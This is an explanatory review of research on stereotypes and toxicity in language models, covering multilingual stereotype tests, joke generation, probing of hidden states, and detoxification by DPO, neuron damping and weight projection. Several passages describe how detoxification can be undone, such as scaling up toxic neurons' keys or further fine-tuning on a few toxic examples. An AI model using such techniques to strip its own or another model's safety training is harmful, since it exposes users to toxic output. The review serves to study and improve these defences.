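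They also predicted, more specifically, that models would produce more harmful associations about a minority when writing in the language of the society where it is a minority. They chose the list of minorities before running any tests. In English, the typical model produced 2.6 more harmful associations about Latin Americans than it averaged in the other languages, and in French it produced 1.7 more about sub-Saharan Africans. But of the 26 comparisons with enough data, only seven matched the prediction, four went the other way and 15 showed no clear difference. The evidence that stereotypes vary with the language is much stronger than the evidence that they vary in the way predicted.

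Three of the four reversals concern Christians, who attract more harmful associations in languages whose speakers are mostly Christian. The English stories suggest a reason, since 78% of their Christian characters have a low income, 46% come from Latin America and 48% are immigrants. Associations that look religious may therefore be about poverty or migration, and a table with only two attributes cannot separate these explanations.

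A model's origin can matter even when the language of the prompts stays the same. Nakanishi, Sano and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Safety of Japanese Large Language Models in Stereotype-Triggering Prompts*, gave three models the same 3,612 Japanese prompts about social groups. Google's Gemma refused 12.2% of them and the Chinese model Qwen refused 29.3%, but the Japanese model LLM-jp refused only 0.3% and was also more likely to write something toxic or negative.

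### Telling a model not to stereotype

Le Jeune and colleagues tested whether asking models to avoid stereotypes reduces them in the stories they write, using 3,555 prompts in three versions. The first had no extra instruction, the second asked for "fairness and objectivity", and the third told the model not to propagate or rely on stereotypes.

Asking for fairness left the number of harmful associations unchanged at 94. When the instruction forbade stereotypes, the number fell to 81, but this 14% drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The drop in harmful and benign associations combined, from 393 to 327, was significant. Forbidding stereotypes also changed which harmful associations appeared, as 30 of the original 94 disappeared and 17 new ones emerged.

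This effect is modest for such a direct request because a model writes each story with no record of the others. It can avoid an insulting portrait of a secretary, but it can't detect from a single story that it has made too many secretaries women.

### Whether the associations only mirror reality

A defender of the models could reply that real people's lives also follow patterns. Women do hold most administrative jobs in many countries, and a model that wrote as if they didn't would be less accurate and no fairer. On this view, a lift above 2 may show only that the model has learned these real patterns.

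The raters also judged whether the associations are frequent in the real world. Of the 50 they considered most harmful, a majority called 26 frequent and 18 not frequent, with no clear answer on the other six. The 18 include the association between Jewish people and finance, in both directions. If the raters are right, at least these 18 cannot be explained as a reflection of reality.

The other 26 are harder to judge, because the raters gave their beliefs without consulting statistics. People who hold a stereotype will say that the pattern is frequent, so a "yes" may show that the association is real or only that the stereotype is widespread.

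A model can exaggerate a real pattern. In the invented table, women are six times as likely as men to have an administrative job. If they were three times as likely in the country where the story is set, the model would have doubled the ratio. Testing this would require employment and census figures for each country. *StereoTales* does not make that comparison, so its results show that models treat groups differently and that British raters object to some of the differences, but not how far the stories depart from the facts.

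Whether a pattern is acceptable depends on how the text will be used, not just on whether the pattern is accurate. A novelist may want characters typical of their time and place, but a teacher preparing 30 short biographies for a careers lesson probably doesn't want them to suggest that non-binary people typically work in the arts. Both could be using the same model with nearly the same prompt.

### Whether the wording gives stereotypes away

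Counting the traits in a story doesn't measure how the story describes them. People tend to describe stereotypical behaviour more abstractly than other behaviour. If models did the same, a program could detect stereotypes from the wording of a text without any information about the group.

In *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025) took 710 pairs of a group and a trait from a Reddit thread in which people named stereotypes that were true of themselves. They had six open models, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, write short texts about, for example, a German who is always on time, a German who is not always on time and a German who hates mice. The models wrote first as an ordinary assistant and then as 11 personas, such as a socialist, a conservative or a member of Generation Z.

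The researchers measured how concrete the words were, on a scale from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete), how specific they were, and how often the text used a negation. Texts about stereotypes, such as punctual Germans, were not the most abstract, although they were expected to be. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the two largest models, had an average concreteness of 2.99 for stereotypical traits, 2.93 for their negations and 2.96 for unrelated traits. With political personas, the averages were 2.95, 2.96 and 2.94. Writing as a member of the group made no difference either, although people usually describe their own group less stereotypically.

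Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that all the texts are abstract enough to convey stereotypes, whatever the trait. That goes further than their evidence, because in the theory they rely on, the sign of a stereotype is a difference in abstraction, and they found almost no difference. The Reddit comments, all of which state a stereotype, were also more concrete than the models' texts, averaging 3.35. A simpler explanation is that these models write about everybody in the same rather general style.

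The researchers did find stereotypes in the content of the 720 responses they read from the two largest models. Themes such as "resilience to hardship" recurred for marginalised groups, always in a positive tone. A program that scores stereotypes in model output therefore needs to check which traits a text attributes to which group, because measuring abstraction alone will not reveal stereotypes.

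### Stereotypes and toxicity in the same jokes

Models write less politely when asked to be funny. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) measured stereotypes and toxicity in the same jokes. They took 10,000 stereotypical jokes from Reddit, removed the punchlines and kept only the openings that were neutral on their own. Six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters then completed each joke five times, both normally and in the style of famous comedians. One model finished a joke with a pun on "bar" that relied on the stereotype of the drunken Irishman.

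Small classifiers, each trained for one task, scored the results, as did a large language model that rated every joke on three-point scales. The figures are averages over the six models.

| Share of jokes | Scorer | Normal prompt | Comedian persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | Classifier | 54.9% | 59.1% |
| Stereotypical | Language model | 57.8% | 58.7% |
| Toxic | Classifier | 70.9% | 75.8% |
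| Toxic | Language model | 34.6% | 39.3% |

These rates don't apply to jokes in general, because every opening came from a stereotypical joke. The toxicity rates are also uncertain, since one scorer labelled twice as many jokes toxic as the other. In a further test on satirical headlines, a language model labelled about 82% of the original, serious headlines toxic, which suggests that it applied the label very broadly. The comparison between prompts is more informative than the rates. Comedian personas raised all four averages, though stereotypes hardly increased by the language model's scores.

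Stereotype and toxicity ratings of the same joke correlated at only 0.26. More toxic jokes tended to be more stereotypical, but toxicity was a weak predictor. This fits the distinction between stereotypes, which are beliefs about a group, and toxic remarks, which drive people away, even though the two should overlap more in jokes than in most text.

Stereotypes and toxicity were also both associated with higher humour ratings, at 0.10 and 0.21 respectively. Similarly, in the headline test, 21% of the GPT-4 satirical headlines that people found funny were stereotypical, compared with 9% of the others. A developer who selected outputs only for humour could therefore increase stereotyping without intending to.

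Dogra and colleagues asked two of the models to complete the jokes "without being offensive". The share of toxic jokes barely changed, from 48% to 46% for OLMo-2-13B and from 27% to 26% for Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model. The share of stereotypical jokes fell much further, from 61% to 52% for OLMo and from 61% to 44% for Mistral. One would expect a request about offence to reduce toxic jokes more than stereotypical ones. The models may have treated "offensive" as meaning jokes about ethnic groups or women, while the scorer also counted crude jokes about nobody in particular as toxic.

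## How toxicity is traced from prompt to output

Dogra and colleagues scored finished jokes, which reveals little about how a model produces them. In aligned probing, Waldis and colleagues score a model's prompts and outputs for toxicity, then train linear probes to predict those scores from the hidden states at every layer. They check whether stronger encoding of toxicity correlates with more or less toxic output, and they skip individual layers to test whether the hidden states influence the output.

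The main comparison covers six base models from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families, along with an instruction-tuned version of each. All 12 have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024, so they are small and old by current standards.

### The worst of 25 outputs

The experiments use about 22,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings. To save computing time, Waldis and colleagues reduced the collection in steps, stopping before its toxicity scores differed significantly from those of the full set. Each model continued every prompt 25 times, producing about 550,000 outputs. The continuations differ because the program draws each token at random from all but the least likely ones. Perspective API then scored the prompts and outputs for its six attributes, which include general toxicity and threat.

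Suppose the prompt "Your cooking is so bad that" scores 0.6 for insult. A model continues it with 24 harmless jokes that score 0.1 each and one nasty remark that scores 0.7. The mean score is only about 0.12, but the highest is 0.7. Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) uses the highest score:

EMT = average over all prompts of the highest score among a prompt's 25 outputs

Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) describes a model's worst case. It depends on the number of continuations sampled per prompt, because the most toxic of 50 will be worse, on average, than the most toxic of 25. Two EMT values are comparable only if they come from the same number of continuations per prompt.

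On toxic prompts (those scoring at least 0.5), the base models had an average EMT of 0.62. The original human continuations of these prompts averaged about 0.34, and Waldis and colleagues conclude that models amplify toxicity more than people do. But the comparison is uneven because it compares the worst of 25 model outputs with a single human text. On the remaining prompts, the models' worst outputs (0.25) were slightly less toxic than the human continuations (0.28).

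### Four settings for the probe

At each layer, Waldis and colleagues average the hidden states of the prompt (h_in) and of the output (h_out) separately. A probe f uses one of these averages to predict the toxicity score of either the prompt (t_in) or the output (t_out), which gives four settings. Encoding strength is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true scores. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the true scores, and 0 if there is no linear relation between them.

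| Setting | What the probe learns | In the cooking example | Highest strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | f(h_in) → t_in | From the prompt's hidden states, predict the prompt's score (0.6) | 0.83 |
| Forward | f(h_out) → t_in | From an output's hidden states, predict the prompt's score (0.6) | 0.73 |
| Output | f(h_out) → t_out | From the nasty remark's hidden states, predict its own score (0.7) | 0.72 |
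| Backward | f(h_in) → EMT | From the prompt's hidden states, predict the highest output score (0.7) | 0.67 |

The strengths are averages over the six base models and six attributes, at the layer where that average is highest. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in the scores that the predictions account for, about 69% in the Input setting and 45% in the Backward setting.

The Backward setting is in effect a forecast, because a model computes the prompt's hidden states before it writes anything. The forecast may partly reflect how toxic the prompt is. Among the base models, the prompt's score correlated with the highest output score at 0.29 for toxic prompts and 0.41 for the others, so a probe that detected only how toxic the prompt was would have some success.

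Waldis and colleagues measured the correlation on texts not used to train the probes, to rule out memorisation. They trained 20 probes for each combination, using four divisions of the data and five random starting points. Probes trained on shuffled scores did far worse than those trained on the real scores.

### Where in the model toxicity is readable

Encoding strength peaks in the first third of the layers and then declines slowly towards the last. The measurements also become less consistent in later layers. Probes at layers 1 and 23 perform about equally well on average, but the standard deviation between probes rises from 0.006 to 0.038.

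Earlier research had looked for toxicity in the model's upper layers. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), for example, trained its probe on the last layer and used it to find "toxic vectors", parts of the model that promote toxic words. The two views are compatible. Waldis and colleagues suggest that lower layers compute a rich representation of the text, which upper layers turn into a choice of words. Translating hidden states into vocabulary would then reveal toxicity mainly in the upper layers, even if the lower layers already represent it.

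In the Forward setting, encoding strength takes six layers to exceed 0.60. This delay suggests that information about the prompt reaches the output's hidden states through the attention part of each layer. A probe could also predict the prompt's toxicity from the output's words alone, since insulting prompts tend to receive insulting continuations, but those words are available from the first layer, so they probably don't explain the later gain.

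Attributes that depend on context, such as threat, are harder to read than those that depend on single words, and they peak at higher layers. Identity attack peaks at layer 7, while sexually explicit content peaks earlier. This makes sense because recognising a threat usually requires combining several words, which takes attention, often across several layers.

The lower correlation could also result from the rarity of threats in these prompts, since a high correlation is harder to achieve when nearly all the true scores are close to zero. But rarity does not explain the later peak, because it should lower the correlation at every layer without moving the peak. The evidence that context-dependent attributes emerge later is therefore better than the evidence that models encode them more weakly.

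Encoding strength is also very stable. When Waldis and colleagues varied the wording of the instruction that asks tuned models to continue a text, EMT varied by up to 0.09, while encoding strength in the Input setting varied by only about 0.001. Storing OLMo's numbers at lower precision made almost no difference to either measure, and both were close to their final values after 100,000 steps of OLMo's training. This stability makes encoding strength convenient to measure, but if a new instruction makes the output more toxic while the encoding of the prompt's toxicity stays the same, encoding strength can't explain the change.

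### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction-tuned models were much less toxic than base models. Their average EMT was 0.33 on toxic prompts and 0.09 on the others, compared with 0.62 and 0.25 for base models. Their EMT on toxic prompts also varied more, from 0.21 for Llama-2-Chat to 0.42 for OLMo-Instruct, whereas all six base models were between 0.58 and 0.63.

Tuned models often insert stock phrases such as "as a helpful assistant", which dilute any toxicity in the rest of the output. Waldis and colleagues therefore recalculated toxicity without the outputs that contained the most frequent phrases. Toxicity rose slightly but remained well below the level of the base models. The improvement over the base models was especially large for context-dependent attributes such as threat, so tuning must do more than suppress a list of bad words.

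Tuning made the models' internal representations encode the prompt's toxicity more strongly and the output's toxicity less strongly. The changes were largest in the upper layers and for attributes that depend less on single words.

Changes in encoding strength are easier to interpret in the Input and Forward settings than in the Output and Backward settings. All models receive the same prompts, so the Input and Forward settings use the same true scores for every model, and a difference in encoding strength reflects a difference in the hidden states. The Output and Backward settings use scores of the model's own outputs. A tuned model writes few toxic outputs, so these scores vary less and are harder to predict. Encoding strength could therefore fall even if tuning left the relevant hidden states unchanged.

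### Two correlations with opposite signs

Waldis and colleagues report two results about encoding strength and toxic output that seem to contradict each other. Across attributes, stronger encoding goes with more toxic output, with correlations of up to 0.81 in the Input setting. But models that encode the prompt's toxicity more strongly tend to produce less toxic output, with a correlation of −0.89 in the Forward setting on toxic prompts.

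Both can be true at once, as these invented figures for two models show.

| Model | Profanity: strength | Profanity: EMT | Threat: strength | Threat: EMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Tuned | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Within each model, profanity is encoded more strongly and has the higher EMT. But the tuned model encodes both attributes more strongly than the base model and generates less of both. Comparing attributes is about which kinds of toxicity are easy to recognise and repeat, while comparing models is about what a model does with a toxic prompt.

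The correlation between attributes may arise because some depend on single words. A probe can easily find a swear word in the hidden states, and a model can easily repeat one, while a threat is harder to find and to repeat. Frequency could also explain it, since common attributes have more varied scores, which helps the probe, and may have a higher EMT simply because they are common. With only six attributes, it is difficult to separate these explanations. Even if the six points were independent, a correlation of 0.81 would only just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and this one is the highest of many that the researchers calculated, layer by layer.

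Waldis and colleagues explain the correlation between models by proposing that models write less toxic text when they encode more about how toxic the prompt is. A model that represents an insult clearly can avoid responding with more insults. The correlation is large, but it comes from 12 models that form two groups. Tuned models are less toxic and encode more about the prompt than the others, so this difference alone could produce most of the correlation.

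Whether a model is instruction-tuned, coded as 1 or 0, correlates with the published EMT values on toxic prompts at −0.94 across the 12 models. This is slightly stronger than the correlation for encoding strength, even though it uses no information from the hidden states. Any other trait that all the tuned models share and the base models lack, such as offering further help, would correlate equally well. A better test would compare the tuned models with each other, since their EMT values vary, but six models are too few to settle the question.

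The correlation across models is also positive in the Backward setting, at 0.71, meaning that more toxic models tend to encode more about the toxicity of what they are about to write. This is weaker evidence than the correlation in the Forward setting, because more toxic models also have more varied output scores for a probe to predict.

### Skipping a layer

Waldis and colleagues tested whether a model uses the information the probes find. They skipped layers 2 to 10 of the base version of OLMo, where encoding is particularly strong, one at a time, leaving out what each would have added to the residual stream.

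EMT rose by 2.0 on average and by 6.2 for layer 7. The increase reached 16.0 for profanity but was small for threat. EMT cannot exceed 1, so these figures must be hundredths or percentages. If they are hundredths, the average increase would raise OLMo's EMT on toxic prompts from 0.58 to 0.60.

From this, Waldis and colleagues conclude that information about a prompt's toxicity causes models to write less toxic text. The direction of the change supports their conclusion, because losing some of this information should have made the output less toxic if OLMo used it only to imitate the prompt. The largest effect occurred at layer 7, which also fits their conclusion because that layer strongly encodes the prompt's toxicity in the hidden states of both the prompt and the output.

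A layer contributes much more than information about toxicity. *No Free Swap* (2026) removed single layers from GPT-2 Medium, an older model with 24 layers, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. Each removal raised perplexity by 5% to 6%. Removing three layers together raised it by 22%, more than the three separate increases combined, because later layers depend on what earlier ones have computed. Skipping OLMo's layer 7 likewise changes what every layer from 8 onwards receives.

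In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), removing one layer from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters sometimes sharply reduced their performance in mathematics and programming. Two of the three models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, are also among the 12 in the toxicity comparison. The models could lose some layers with little effect, and which layers mattered most depended on the model and the task.

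Other evidence suggests that general damage is usually slight. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that only the first layer was crucial and deleting any other layer barely increased perplexity. Since Waldis and colleagues left layer 1 alone, OLMo probably still wrote fluent text. But perplexity is an average over many tokens, while EMT depends on the worst of 25 outputs. A slightly impaired model may insert a stray swear word more often, and one is enough to raise the maximum. A threat requires several words that fit together, so the same impairment would add few threats. General damage could therefore produce the large increase for profanity and the small one for threat that Waldis and colleagues found.

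On their project page, Waldis and colleagues more cautiously describe skipping layers as a way to "simulate the removal" of toxicity-related information. A more precise test would remove only the direction the probe found, as in the toy example with models A and B, and compare the result with removing a random direction of the same size. If the output became more toxic only when the probe's direction was removed, general damage to the model would be an unlikely explanation. The existing test shows that some of OLMo's early layers help keep its output less toxic, but not which of their contributions has this effect.

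### What detoxification removes

Waldis and colleagues ran a separate experiment that complicates the idea that better information about the prompt makes models less toxic. They compared three models with versions that other researchers had detoxified using DPO. On toxic prompts, EMT fell from 0.63 to 0.33 for Llama-2, from 0.63 to 0.29 for Llama-3, and from 0.37 to 0.18 for Aya-23, which was already instruction-tuned.

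Encoding strength also fell in all four settings and in every layer, with the largest drops in the upper layers. The detoxified models thus wrote less toxic text while encoding less about the toxicity of their prompts. Instruction tuning increased encoding strength but also reduced toxicity. Llama-3-Instruct has an EMT of 0.38, not far from the detoxified version's 0.29. Encoding strength alone therefore does not predict how toxic a model will be.

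The losses extended beyond toxicity. Probes also became worse at predicting how many words a prompt contains, which suggests that DPO disturbed the hidden states more generally. The losses were concentrated in the upper layers, and Waldis and colleagues take this as a sign that DPO changes models superficially, which would make its effects easy to undo. They recommend checking which other abilities such training removes.

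*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) studied a smaller model, with about 1 billion parameters. After DPO guided by an ordinary toxicity classifier, existing probes detected toxicity much less accurately, but new probes trained on the changed model were highly accurate again. This suggests that the training altered how the model represented toxicity without erasing that information.

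The two studies measure different things, which may explain why one finds a substantial loss and the other a recovery. A probe that sorts texts into toxic and non-toxic needs only a broad distinction, whereas a probe that predicts toxicity scores must also distinguish 0.6 from 0.8. Detoxification could blur these finer differences while preserving the broad one. Probes used to monitor a model's internals therefore need retraining whenever the model changes.

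### Four conditions for other properties

Waldis and colleagues present toxicity as an example and caution that models may not encode other properties, or pass them from prompt to output, in the same way. Extending the analysis depends on four conditions, and toxicity meets some of them better than others.

1. Somebody can score texts for the property. Perspective API has done this for toxicity, although it closes at the end of 2026. Every later step inherits the scorer's mistakes. If the scorer overrates "I'm a gay man", a probe gets a better correlation by overrating it too.

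2. Hidden states encode the score. For toxicity, the evidence is strong, because probes did well on new texts and badly on shuffled scores.

3. What the hidden states encode affects the output. The correlations and the layer-skipping test are consistent with this, but other differences between models could explain the correlations, and general damage could explain the test.

4. Changing what the hidden states encode changes the output as intended. Aligned probing provides little evidence here. Skipping layers made OLMo more toxic, and DPO does not aim at any particular change to the hidden states.

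If stereotypes resemble threats inside a model as they do in text, the best layers for detecting them should be higher than those for swear words, and the correlations may be lower. Simple interventions such as skipping a layer may have little effect on stereotypes. Instruction tuning might have a larger effect, given how much it reduced threats, but developers train models to avoid threats far more deliberately than to avoid flattering generalisations.

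The method would also need to change, because averaging over every token dilutes the link between a group and a trait, especially in a long text. In "Older employees struggle with technology", that link can appear only from "struggle" onwards, because attention does not bring in information from later tokens. Researchers could instead probe the tokens that name the trait, if they can find them.

Stereotypes are also harder to trace from the prompt. The prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* range from harmless to highly toxic, so the Input and Forward settings have varied scores to predict. A request for a story about a woman going to a concert contains no stereotype, and neither do most of the prompts that Le Jeune and colleagues used. Nearly all the input scores for such prompts would be zero, leaving only the Output and Backward settings. Backward, which could reveal a stereotype before the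 model writes it, had the lowest encoding strength for toxicity.

EMT would not transfer easily either, because it uses only the highest score of any single output. A model could make the secretary a woman in all 25 stories and still have a maximum score near zero.

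## How toxicity is located and reduced inside models

When Waldis and colleagues skipped a layer of OLMo, they removed everything that layer contributes, whether or not it related to toxicity. Other researchers have changed much smaller parts of a model, down to single neurons and single directions in the hidden states. Their experiments provide most of the evidence that changing what a model encodes can change its output as intended. However, each method relies on a resource that happens to exist for toxicity, such as a large labelled corpus or a list of telltale words.

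### What a single neuron adds

The multilayer perceptron in each layer, also called the feed-forward layer, consists of neurons. A neuron has a key and a value vector, both of them lists of numbers as long as the hidden state. The key determines when the neuron is active, and the value vector determines what it then adds to the hidden state h:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · h)

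Here kᵢ is the key of neuron i, vᵢ is its value vector, and mᵢ is its activation, which is high when the key matches the hidden state. The function σ leaves large positive matches almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones to nearly zero. GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 neurons in each of its 24 layers, so it adds up nearly 100,000 weighted value vectors for every token. Newer models such as Llama calculate activations in a more complicated way, but the output is still a weighted sum of value vectors.

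Suppose we add a neuron with the key (1, 0) and the value vector (1, 1) to toy model B, which writes "stupid" after an insult and "kind" after a greeting. After the insult, with hidden state (1, 3), the match is 1, so the neuron adds (1, 1). After the greeting, with hidden state (0, 1), the match is 0, so it adds nothing. The weights for the lead of "stupid" over "kind" are (4, −1), so the neuron increases that lead by 4 − 1 = 3 after the insult and does not change it after the greeting.

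The same calculation lets researchers read a value vector as a list of words. They multiply the vector by each token's unembedding weights, which shows how much the neuron raises or lowers that token's score. They then sort the tokens by this effect. The list shows only the neuron's direct effect on the scores, because later layers also process what the neuron adds.

### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues searched GPT-2 Medium for value vectors that promote toxic words. They first trained a linear probe on the Jigsaw dataset, which contains 561,808 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly. Its weights form a direction in the hidden states, and the researchers selected the 128 value vectors closest to that direction.

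When the researchers converted these toxic vectors into words, one from layer 19 gave obscenities along with "garbage" and "trash". Another gave "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", so the search found more than swearing. The researchers also broke the 128 vectors down into their main shared directions. One of these directions corresponds largely to sexual words about women, which they attribute to the dataset and the model. A search for toxicity can therefore find a direction that is partly about a social group.

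Lee and colleagues tested what the vectors do by subtracting them from the last layer's hidden states while the model continued 1,199 prompts known to provoke extremely toxic text. Subtracting the probe's direction lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245, and subtracting only the vector from layer 19 lowered it to 0.305. GPT-2 originally completed "You are such a piece of" with an obscenity, but after the subtraction it wrote "work". Perplexity rose from 21.7 to about 23.5.

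Subtracting a single vector out of nearly 100,000 removed a third of the toxicity. But the researchers chose how strongly to subtract it, and they subtracted it at every token, whether or not its neuron was active. The result therefore shows that subtracting the vector can effectively steer GPT-2 away from toxic words, but not that the neuron was responsible for them.

### How DPO reduces toxicity

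Lee and colleagues also trained GPT-2 with DPO, which reduced its toxicity to 0.208. The weights barely changed, and every part of the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). The toxic vectors remained but were less active, because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the hidden states, which then matched the toxic neurons' keys less closely.

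If DPO only makes the hidden states bypass the toxic vectors, its effect should be easy to undo. The researchers multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by 10, so that even a weak match would activate them strongly. Toxicity returned to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and perplexity stayed the same.

DPO may work mainly by suppressing a few toxic neurons. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on four models by activation patching. They ran each original model with the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons set to their average values after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, with the highest share in GPT-2 Medium, the model on which the explanation was based.

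The rest of the effect is spread across the whole network. A neuron can reduce toxicity by adding less of a toxic vector or more of a vector that points the opposite way. Activations can also be slightly negative, which reverses the vector's effect. Neurons therefore fall into four groups, based on the vector's direction and the sign of the activation. DPO slightly changes the activations of nearly all neurons, and between 52% and 58% of them move the hidden state away from the toxic direction. The others move it towards that direction, but by less in total.

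Yang and colleagues then patched all the neurons in the four groups that had moved the hidden state away from toxicity. They also tried a version that needs no training and changes the activations of 55% of the neurons by only 1%, in whichever direction reduces toxicity. The table gives average toxicity scores from Detoxify, an open classifier, on the same 1,199 prompts.

| Model | Original | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | 1% edit | DPO |
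|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.216 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.125 | 0.191 |

The 1% edit matches or beats DPO at reducing toxicity in all four models, but it somewhat degrades the text. For Llama, a measure of word overlap with real Wikipedia articles fell from 0.225 to 0.196 with the edit, but only to 0.221 with DPO.

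These results are better evidence than skipping a layer that models use the direction a toxicity probe finds. The researchers chose which neurons to patch by their relation to that direction, then scored the resulting text with a separate classifier. Toxicity went up when they patched the neurons that had moved towards the toxic direction.

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, reached a similar conclusion about toxic neurons by switching them off. Removing the 500 most toxic value vectors lowered toxicity by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. They found that vectors classed as non-toxic promote swear words when their activation is negative, so the remaining vectors can compensate for the removed ones.

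The edit by Yang and colleagues doesn't need a labelled corpus. In one version, they replaced the probe with the average embedding of five swear words minus the average embedding of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token before the first layer. They edited slightly more neurons in this version (60%), and toxicity fell to between 0.16 and 0.26. Five words probably couldn't do the same for stereotypes, since every word in "Older employees struggle with technology" is harmless.

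### Training a model to erase the difference

Since DPO leaves in place the parts of a model that can produce toxic text, some researchers train models to remove the information that distinguishes toxic from non-toxic text. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of data as DPO, a prompt with one toxic and one non-toxic continuation. They attach a small classifier to the model's last layer and train it to predict from each token's hidden state whether the token belongs to the toxic or the non-toxic continuation. At the same time, they train the language model to make the classifier fail, while keeping the language model's predictions on the non-toxic continuations close to those of the original model.

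After this training, GPT-2 Small had a toxicity score of 0.096, compared with 0.151 after DPO, on prompts from the training dataset, which Lee and colleagues had built for their DPO experiment. The researchers also tried to bring the toxicity back by training the models further, in one case on only ten toxic examples, and report that their method resisted this better than the alternatives. They apply the classifier to single tokens because an average over a whole text could look harmless while a few tokens still carried the toxic information. This works well for swear words. It would work less well for a stereotype if the group appears in one sentence and the trait in another, although the hidden state of a later token can combine the two.

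Probes can also guide DPO. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* uses probes on the model's hidden states to identify the less toxic of two answers, then trains the model to prefer that answer. The researchers present this as a proof of concept and did not expect it to beat training with an ordinary classifier, because toxicity is easy to detect in the output. The approach would be more valuable for a property that is easier to detect in hidden states than in text.

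### Damping neurons that detect toxicity

The remaining methods do not retrain the model. AURA, which Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) describe in *Whispering Experts*, turns neurons down according to how well they detect toxicity:

1. Run the model on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from the Jigsaw dataset, and record each neuron's highest response to each sentence.
2. For each neuron, calculate the probability that a random toxic sentence gets a higher response than a random non-toxic one. This probability is called the AUROC. It is 0.5 for a neuron that cannot tell them apart and 1 for a perfect detector.
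3. If the AUROC is above 0.5, multiply the neuron's response by 1 − 2 × (AUROC − 0.5).

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.6 keeps 80% of its response, and one with an AUROC of 0.9 keeps 20%. Developers can build these factors into the weights, so the changed model runs as fast as the original.

Mistral-7B's toxicity score on *RealToxicityPrompts* fell from 0.380 to 0.173, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.24 to 6.96. The smallest model, GPT2-XL, improved less, from 0.382 to 0.289. The method also worked better on non-toxic prompts, where Mistral's score dropped by about two thirds (0.283 to 0.088), than on toxic ones, where it dropped by a third (0.738 to 0.486).

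Suau and colleagues ran the control that the layer-skipping experiment lacked. Damping random neurons in another model, MPT-7B, made its text worse but hardly changed its toxicity, so general damage cannot explain the improvement. Gradual damping also matters, since switching off every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 raised MPT-7B's perplexity from 6 to more than 1,000. This happened because many of those neurons detect toxicity only slightly better than chance and also serve other functions.

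AURA needs no list of bad words, but it can only find what the labelled sentences contain. It failed against some instructions to be "unethical" and "foolish", which Suau and colleagues attribute to the lack of such content in Jigsaw's toxic sentences. *SGM* (2025) also suggests that the examples matter. It applies a similar method to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that processes images as well as text. The model kept 92.9% of its score on a test of general ability when the examples combined images and text, compared with 78.7% under a version of AURA that used text alone.

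Suau and colleagues expect AURA to work for any concept that a set of sentences can represent, but they tested it only on toxicity. Recording the highest response in a sentence makes sense for toxicity because one obscenity can make a whole comment toxic.

### Projecting toxicity out of the weights

Instead of looking for toxic neurons, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, look for toxic directions and remove them from every value vector in the later layers. Their method, ProFS, uses pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences:

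1. At each layer, subtract the hidden state of the non-toxic sentence from that of the toxic one.
2. Remove from these differences the average direction of the non-toxic sentences, which mostly represents punctuation and very common words.
3. Use singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to find the few directions that account for most of what is left. The researchers kept two for GPT-2 Medium and ten for larger models.
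4. Remove those directions from each value vector v:

new v = v − (v · d₁)d₁ − … − (v · dₖ)dₖ

Here d₁ to dₖ are the toxic directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Removing them is the same operation as ablating a probe's direction from a hidden state, except that the researchers edit the weights once and remove several directions together.

With 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences, ProFS reduced GPT-2 Medium's toxicity from 48% to 27%. DPO reduced it to 36% with 2,000 pairs. Perplexity rose from 29.7 to 32.5 with ProFS, but only to 29.9 with DPO. ProFS also works when half of the pairs have their labels swapped, because it looks for the line along which the two sentences differ, and that line is the same whichever sentence is labelled toxic.

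Without step 2, toxicity fell to 10%, by far the best score, but perplexity rose to 95 and the model wrote nonsense, including fragments of code. GPT-2 could no longer produce normal sentences without the common words. Nonsense is rarely toxic, so a low toxicity score alone doesn't show that a method works.

ProFS depends on pairs that differ in little besides toxicity. Uppaal and colleagues took theirs from the dataset that Lee and colleagues had generated for DPO, in which a toxicity probe guided the generation of the toxic versions. Even so, only the first two directions in GPT-2 consist of toxic words. The third includes "disclaimer" and "opinion", and the fourth "nation" and "globalization". Removing all four would also have removed some of the model's political vocabulary, but with toxicity, researchers can easily see from the words where to stop.

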